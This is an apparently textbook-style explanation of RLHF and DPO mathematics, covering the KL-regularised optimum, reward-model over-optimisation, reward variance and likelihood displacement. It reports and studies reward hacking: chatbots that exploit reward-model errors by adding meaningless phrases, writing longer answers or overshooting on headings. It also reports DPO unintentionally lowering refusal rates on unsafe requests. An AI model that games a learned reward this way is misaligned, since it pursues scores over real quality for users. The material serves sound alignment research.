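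The best policy with the penalty has a simple formula, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few steps. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

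where dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels and leaves

$$J=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The chatbot's parameters don't affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never below zero. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the chatbot's distribution equals $\pi^*$.

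Suppose the reference model writes one response with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and the reward model scores the second response 1 higher. At $\beta=1$, the second response's weight is $0.3\times e=0.815$, while the first keeps its weight of 0.7. The second response's probability becomes $0.815/1.515=0.538$.

| β | Probability of the second response | KL divergence from the reference model |
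|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 1.203 |

A score difference of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their scores differ by 1. At $\beta=1$, when the chatbot writes one of the two, it writes the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, which is also the share of raters that the Bradley–Terry model predicts will prefer it. A lower $\beta$ makes the chatbot choose that response more often than the raters did.

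The formula depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the scores, so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its score. Korbak and colleagues compare the formula to Bayesian inference, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the prior belief about what to write and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence that updates it.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a $\beta$ of 0.05 to train chatbots with PPO. At that value, a lead of 1 in score multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the optimal chatbot would write almost only the highest-scoring responses. Real training may stop far short of this optimum because developers commonly make only a few passes through the prompts. The result therefore also depends on how quickly training changes the chatbot and which responses it reaches first.

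The KL penalty also applies only to the prompts used in this stage, and the chatbot's other abilities can decline. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these declines without lowering contractors' ratings of the chatbot.

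### When scale and constants matter

Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, because $e^{2r/\beta}=e^{r/(\beta/2)}$. A reward model that has become overconfident through too much training therefore weakens the KL penalty, even if it still ranks every response as before. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes how some versions of PPO adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. In those versions, doubling the scores should make little lasting difference, because the adjustment would roughly double $\beta$ too.

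Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because it multiplies every response's weight and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$. This is useful because the pairwise loss doesn't determine $c(x)$.

The algorithms that search for this optimum are more sensitive. A simple policy-gradient method samples a response and raises its log-probability in proportion to its score. If two responses score 101.2 and 99.7, the method raises the log-probability of whichever one it samples with a weight of about 100, and the difference of 1.5 becomes clear only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 100.45 changes the weights to 0.75 and −0.75. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the gradient's noise without changing its average.

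PPO estimates this baseline with a second network, the value network, which predicts the reward a response will eventually receive. If the scores average 100 and the value network starts by predicting 0, its early estimates are far too low. Lambert describes starting the value network from the reward model as the standard set by InstructGPT. This presumably helps the value network learn each prompt's typical score sooner.

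Clipping can also make the zero point matter. The procedure in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) normalises the scores using a running mean and variance, clips extreme values, and then adds the KL penalty. In the earlier example, two answers about the sky scored 3.0 and 1.5, while two poems scored −1.0 and −2.5. Clipping these scores to between −1.5 and 1.5 would erase the difference between the answers about the sky, but the better poem would still score higher than the other. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before adding the penalty also changes the balance between the scores and the penalty. If the standard deviation is 4, this has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by 4.

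Fixed penalties have a similar problem. Reward models can give unpredictable scores to answers cut off by the length limit, so Lambert recommends giving these answers a penalty instead of a score. If the penalty were −2, a poem that broke off halfway would get a higher reward than the complete poem that scored −2.5. The developer can avoid this by setting the penalty below the scores of complete answers to the same prompt.

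### Why a low pairwise loss is not enough

The pairwise loss is an average over the pairs that developers collected, but reinforcement learning trains the chatbot toward the responses with the highest scores. A reward-model mistake that is too rare to affect the average much can therefore determine what the chatbot learns.

Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's responses contains a meaningless phrase, and the reward model mistakenly scores those responses 8 points above all the others. If developers sample pairs from the reference model, only about 0.2% of the pairs contain one response with the phrase and one without. Even if raters always reject the response with the phrase, these pairs add only about 0.016 to the reward model's average loss. But at $\beta=1$, the optimal chatbot gives responses with the phrase a total weight of $0.001\times e^8\approx2.98$, compared with 0.999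 for all the others, so it would write the phrase in about 75% of its responses. At $\beta=2$, the share would be about 5%.

Collecting more pairs from the reference model would help slowly, because few of them would contain the phrase. Pairs from the partly trained chatbot would contain it much more often. Ouyang and colleagues say developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best chatbot, training a new reward model on them, and then training a new chatbot. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which repeatedly retraining the reward model slowed this kind of failure, although each round helped less than the one before.

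### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising the learned score past the point where the responses stop improving. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human ratings, which would have been too expensive for so many tests. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses for the proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

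"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses two methods to raise the learned score. The first is reinforcement learning with PPO, usually with no KL penalty. The second is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the chatbot, but the distribution of responses that users see has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$ from the chatbot's original distribution, which is 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$.

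The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and set that model's average gold score to 0. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both, $a$ controls the early gain and $b$ the later loss. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, for example, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, and falls back to its starting value at $d=5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. They caution that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

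If the scores of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the optimal chatbot raises the average score by $s^2/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain is therefore $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which explains the square root. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The gold score follows this gain only as long as the two reward models agree.

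Random errors alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold score and the noise have the same variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point better on the gold score. Half the apparent gain is noise, but the gold score still rises. Since the measured gold scores fell, the proxies' errors must have had some other structure, such as overrating unusual responses that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

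Chatbots trained against larger proxy models reached higher gold scores. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely improved on chance. Four passes through the same data gave no better gold score than one, while a single pass through four times as much data gave a much better score. Larger chatbots gained less from training against the proxy, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller chatbots.

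Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a given gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Adding a KL penalty let the chatbot reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score, so its effect was like stopping the training earlier. This result counts against Korbak and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty succeeds because of the penalty rather than reward maximisation, since the gold score rose substantially even without a penalty. But PPO also limits how much the chatbot can change in each update. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

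The same pattern appears in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted well. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

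### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. A small $K$ leaves some of the information in the data unused. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with.

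They assume that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, so under this assumption it provides no information about any others. Even with perfect use of the data, one can only identify the best of those $2M$ responses, whose quality is on average at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the mean. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

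To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for one based on $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger ones. The results therefore support sharply diminishing returns much more strongly than they support the square root itself.

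In the experiment, every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve may therefore partly measure the benefit of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot. They used best-of-$n$ and applied the formula for $\pi^*$ to the 8,192 sampled responses, giving high-scoring ones more weight. PPO can move the chatbot towards responses unlike any of those samples, and the proxy's errors may be worse there.

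### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also fail by making training too slow. Suppose a chatbot gives one of two responses, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the reward model scores the second $\Delta$ higher. The variance of the reward is $0.7\times0.3\times\Delta^2$, and the slope of the average reward with respect to the second response's logit is $0.7\times0.3\times\Delta$. If $\Delta$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.0021 and the slope from 0.21 to 0.021. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but each update changes the chatbot much less.

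In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether gold or learned, grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$. Here $V$ is the average variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the initial chatbot's responses. A variance 100 times smaller therefore raises the lower bound on this time by a factor of about 4.6.

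Rescaling the scores can increase their variance, but Razin and colleagues had already put all their reward models on a common scale. The remaining differences in variance came from how well each model separated the responses that this chatbot was likely to write. A reward model might distinguish expert answers from poor ones very well and still give nearly equal scores to everything a weak chatbot produces.

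In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot with several reward models. Some had learned from pairs of the chatbot's own responses and others from pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset. A larger reward model served as the gold standard. The researchers also compressed the gaps between the larger model's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
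|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the chatbot | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the chatbot | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model had perfect accuracy, but training on it raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first few epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the gold score faster than training directly on the gold score. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned models and could start to fall.

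Across the six reward models other than the gold model, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score after one epoch. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because this small group includes the artificially compressed model. Accuracy still clearly helped, because more accurate models usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence.

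Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows why high variance isn't enough. They used four public reward models to train several chatbots. One reward model had the highest variance for every chatbot. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between chatbots.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better chatbot?

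Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. In most categories of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. Malik and colleagues tested whether results on this benchmark predict how useful a reward model is.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores mostly do better at best-of-$n$ selection too. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions in maths, programming, factual knowledge and other areas. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. This makes sense because only the order of the scores matters when picking from a list, and 16 samples don't go far beyond what the reference model normally writes.

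With reinforcement learning, the relation between a reward model's benchmark score and the chatbot's performance was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B, starting from its SFT version, which averaged 54.1 on their tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse chatbots, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced chatbots with similar test averages, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO.

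Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this when they had been built from a chatbot in a different model family, or trained on different kinds of prompts than PPO used. One possible reason is that such reward models separate this chatbot's responses poorly, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, but Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own chatbot instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

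They also found that the common practice of training reward models for a single epoch may be too cautious. Eight of the 18 best models in one comparison were trained for two epochs, and several models trained for more than one epoch worked well in PPO.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots after reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a chatbot trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the chatbot achieved the best results on a chat benchmark that adjusts for style. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a maths competition, but the choice of reward model hardly affected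 programming performance.

Reward models that write out a judgement have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot with each of two such models that had similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. One chatbot kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions, while the other's average score collapsed.

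*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why accuracy predicts so little. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors do no harm and a few can help. If a reward model misjudges a response that the chatbot almost never writes, training hardly changes. An error can help when it gives a low score to a mediocre response that would otherwise hinder the chatbot's improvement.

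Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.69. The average reward is −0.44. In the simplest case, each response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. The rate is 0.014 for the best response and 0.372 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as much. The chatbot can then come to favor the mediocre response and take a very long time to move away from it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1 also, only the best response's logit grows.

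Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long, but only for a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. They found a similar effect in a real 1.7-billion-parameter chatbot. They asked it to meet two requirements in each answer and gave half a point for each one it met. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the chatbot sometimes learned only the easy one. A reward for meeting both together could teach it to meet both.

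They also designed a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the chatbot's average. They compared it with ordinary accuracy by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer choosing between reward models therefore still has reason to run a short trial with each one on the chatbot, and to have people or an independent judge compare the responses before and after.

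## When do comparisons teach more than demonstrations, and can one loss use both?

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning takes much more work than fine-tuning on demonstrations, so developers need to know when comparisons are worth it. One way to find out is to train models with each loss on the same data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

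### The same pairs, used two ways

Each training example had a good response and a bad one. Askell and colleagues trained imitation models by applying the SFT loss to only the good response, with the prompt masked, and preference models by applying the pairwise loss to both responses. They then tested how well each kind of model ranked new responses, using the preference model's score and the imitation model's average log-probability per token.

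| Kind of task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Summaries, sensible continuations of an event (HellaSwag), pleasantness of two situations (utilitarianism) | Preference models did much better, and their lead often grew with model size |
| Right or wrong | Python functions, the missing last word of a passage (Lambada), four other sets of ethical judgements | The two did about equally well |

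The summary dataset had 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. For the programming test, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests. They had their models rewrite each function eight times, then paired versions that passed the tests with versions that failed.

They explain that when quality is a matter of degree, a developer must choose between imitating only the very best responses, which leaves little data, and imitating many responses of lower quality, which teaches the model to write similar ones. The better of two summaries may still be poor, but the pairwise loss can use the pair without treating the better one as an example to imitate.

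The tie on ethical judgements with two possible labels also has a mathematical explanation. Suppose the model gives all its probability to the labels "right" and "wrong", with logits $z_1$ for the correct label and $z_2$ for the other. The softmax probability of the correct label is then $\sigma(z_1-z_2)$, so the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z_1-z_2)$, which is the pairwise loss with logits as scores. Raising one label's probability lowers the other's, and the rejected label adds no information.

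That argument doesn't cover code, because a function can be correct or incorrect in many ways. Askell and colleagues suspect that imitation did well on code because their models had already seen a lot of Python. They contrast their result with work on maths problems from the same year. There, a model trained to recognise correct solutions benefited more from extra data than one trained by imitation. That work used only thousands of problems, so its imitation model probably started from a weaker position.

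All these tests measure how well a model ranks text, but a chatbot has to write it. Log-probability is a poor measure of quality, since an accurate summary with unusual wording can be less probable than a bland, inaccurate one. A model that ranks summaries badly by log-probability could therefore still write good ones. The preference models were also flawed judges, since in the programming test their top choice was sometimes less likely to be correct when they had more samples to choose from.

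### What InstructGPT's ratings measure

Human ratings of finished chatbots avoid this problem. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time (±2 points), which is a score lead of about 1.0 under the Bradley–Terry model.

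But InstructGPT had several advantages over the SFT model besides a different loss. It started from the same demonstrations, then learned from the contractors' rankings, many more prompts and its own responses. The ratings show that the whole procedure worked, but they can't show whether the contractors' time would have been better spent writing more demonstrations.

The choice of demonstrations also made a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which consist of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. The contractors preferred these models' responses to the SFT model's only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. The SFT and T0 models were trained with the same loss, yet the SFT model's advantage over the T0 model was as large as InstructGPT's over the SFT model. Classification and question answering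 made up only about 18% of customers' requests, so the public collections matched those requests poorly.

### Putting the chatbot into the pairwise loss

To isolate the effect of comparisons, researchers need a way to train the chatbot on a fixed set of pairs, without new samples or new prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) provides one. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the score:

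$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is hard to compute, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. *Direct Preference Optimization* therefore replaces $\pi^*$ with the chatbot being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and puts the result into the pairwise loss:

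$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

A response's score is now $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since training began. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48. The chatbot starts as a copy of the reference model, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the log-probabilities to −49 and −53, the changes are +1 and −5. At $\beta=0.1$, $\Delta$ is $0.1\times(1+5)=0.6$, and the loss falls to 0.44.

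The gradient combines the updates from both of the original losses:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

Inside the brackets, the first term is the SFT update for the chosen response, and the second is the SFT update for the rejected response with its sign reversed. The factor in front also scales a reward model's updates, so pairs that the chatbot already separates widely have little effect. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without this factor can cause the chatbot to degenerate.

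In principle, the substitution loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues, who developed DPO, proved under mild assumptions that for any set of scores, some policy can represent them up to a constant for each prompt, and such constants don't affect the pairwise loss. In practice, DPO is simpler to run. PPO needs a reward model and usually a value network, and the chatbot has to write new responses throughout training. DPO needs only the chatbot, the reference model and the pairs.

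DPO's main disadvantage is that it has no separate reward model to score new responses as training proceeds. A reward model can score whatever the chatbot writes, even for prompts that nobody has labelled, whereas DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a response absent from the data provides no preference signal. With DPO, a developer also can't simply add a length penalty or the result of an automated check to the score, as they can with reinforcement learning.

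DPO also controls drift less directly. PPO applies its KL penalty to the chatbot's own responses, while DPO applies $\beta$ only to the two responses in each pair. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the amount of drift depends partly on when the developer stops training.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When they tested the same models on news articles, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. For dialogue, the publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than its base model. These results are stronger evidence that DPO works than that it beats well-tuned reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a fierce debate among researchers after DPO's release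 about which approach was better.

### Training only on the chosen responses

In the same summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues also fine-tuned the SFT model further on the chosen summaries alone, as a control for the extra data. The model didn't improve significantly. DPO had the same starting point and the same chosen summaries, and neither method sampled new summaries during training, so DPO's gain must have come from using the rejected summaries too.

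A more demanding test uses chosen responses that are worse than the model's own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) filtered the UltraFeedback preference dataset, removing every response written by chatbots that people had rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained two Llama models on what remained and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

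| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT pulled both models down towards the weaker responses, as expected from a loss that rewards copying. DPO on the same responses slightly improved both. Geng and colleagues argue that the quality difference within a pair gives the model a direction for improvement, even when neither response is good enough to imitate.

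They tested this idea with a quality they could count exactly, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 sections on average.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 sections | None | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 sections | None | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
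| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

A preference for three sections over two made the model write 81, with almost every word as a new heading. When both responses had three sections, the number hardly changed, so the effect came from the difference and not from DPO itself. The result is also a warning. The pairs showed that more sections were better but contained nothing to show how many were too many. (SFT on nine sections also overshot, which imitation alone doesn't explain.)

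In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses as the chosen ones and those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family as the rejected ones. DPO raised the larger model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is too small to mean much alone, but it fits the pattern.

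At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data in the Tülu 3 recipe. The original data used responses from strong models, and GPT-4o chose the best ones at a cost of about $10,000. The replacement paired responses from 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. On 11 benchmarks, the resulting 8-billion-parameter chatbot matched Tülu 3. All these experiments started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. A base model could still learn a lot by imitating a weak chatbot's answers.

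Imitation does better than comparison when the chosen responses are better than the model's average attempt, as correct solutions to maths problems are. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled solutions to school maths problems from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The model's accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark rose from 55.6% to 65.2% with SFT on the correct solutions, but only to 61.8% with DPO on the pairs.

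Comparisons also need enough data and clear labels. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model learned to write sonnets. Adding DPO with 97 pairs improved its score by 0.19 points over SFT alone, on a baseline of about 42. Using 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts didn't help. However, the score measured overlap with existing text, which favours imitation. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) found that DPO alone did no better than SFT for a 350-million-parameter model. In many of the training pairs, the two responses were about equally harmful. DPO helped when it followed SFT.

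Even carefully chosen pairs may add little that people notice. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human assessors preferred a model trained with SFT and DPO somewhat more often than one trained with SFT alone, but the difference was statistically inconclusive.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. The loss can fall because the chosen response becomes more likely, or because both log-probabilities fall but the rejected response's falls more. Suppose a chatbot can give the chosen response, the rejected response or a third response that isn't in the data. The table compares two possible results of training at $\beta=0.1$.

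| | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | DPO loss | SFT loss on the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Result A | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.567 | 0.511 |
| Result B | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.567 | 1.897 |

In both results, the chosen response is 15 times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same. But in result B the chatbot mostly gives the third response, which nobody has judged. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the DPO loss is 0 even though the unjudged response has a probability of 0.8.

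The fall is common in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test pairs as well as in training. The fall also tends to continue once it starts. In the main experiment of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three.

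This can happen because responses share parameters. If every response had its own adjustable logit, it couldn't happen in a single pair, because DPO would raise the chosen response's logit, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest alone. Suppose a chatbot must answer with one token, and the training pair prefers "No" to "Never". Suppose also that increasing a feature in the network's hidden state by one unit adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". DPO increases this feature because doing so widens the gap between "No" and "Never". If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, a one-unit increase changes them to about 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46, making the preferred answer less likely and its opposite more likely.

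Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment* and named it likelihood displacement. Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

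| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The third row is harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer. But when the two answers in the pair had similar meanings, the probability often moved to an answer with the opposite meaning. Whatever "No" and "Never" have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the update can leave out the most important part of the answer.

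In a larger experiment, Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often, but it made them refuse less often. The researchers sampled two responses to each request and labelled refusals as preferred. The chatbots already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

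To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the network's hidden states over the chosen response and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

$$H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

which is high when the rejected response produces hidden states that point in the same direction as the chosen one's. Training on the pairs with the highest scores made the chosen responses much less likely, and training on those with the lowest scores made them more likely. Counting how many words or characters the two responses shared didn't predict this.

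A chosen response can lose probability during successful training, because improving on it requires shifting probability to better responses. Suppose three responses have true scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. At $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the middle response a probability of only 0.11, although it would be the chosen response in a pair with the worst one. The model that wrote 81 sections presumably also gave less probability to responses with three sections. In *AIPO* (2024), a chatbot trained with a variant of DPO improved even though the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. A developer therefore has to look at what the chatbot writes, since a fall in these probabilities doesn't show whether it got better or worse.

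### Adding the SFT loss

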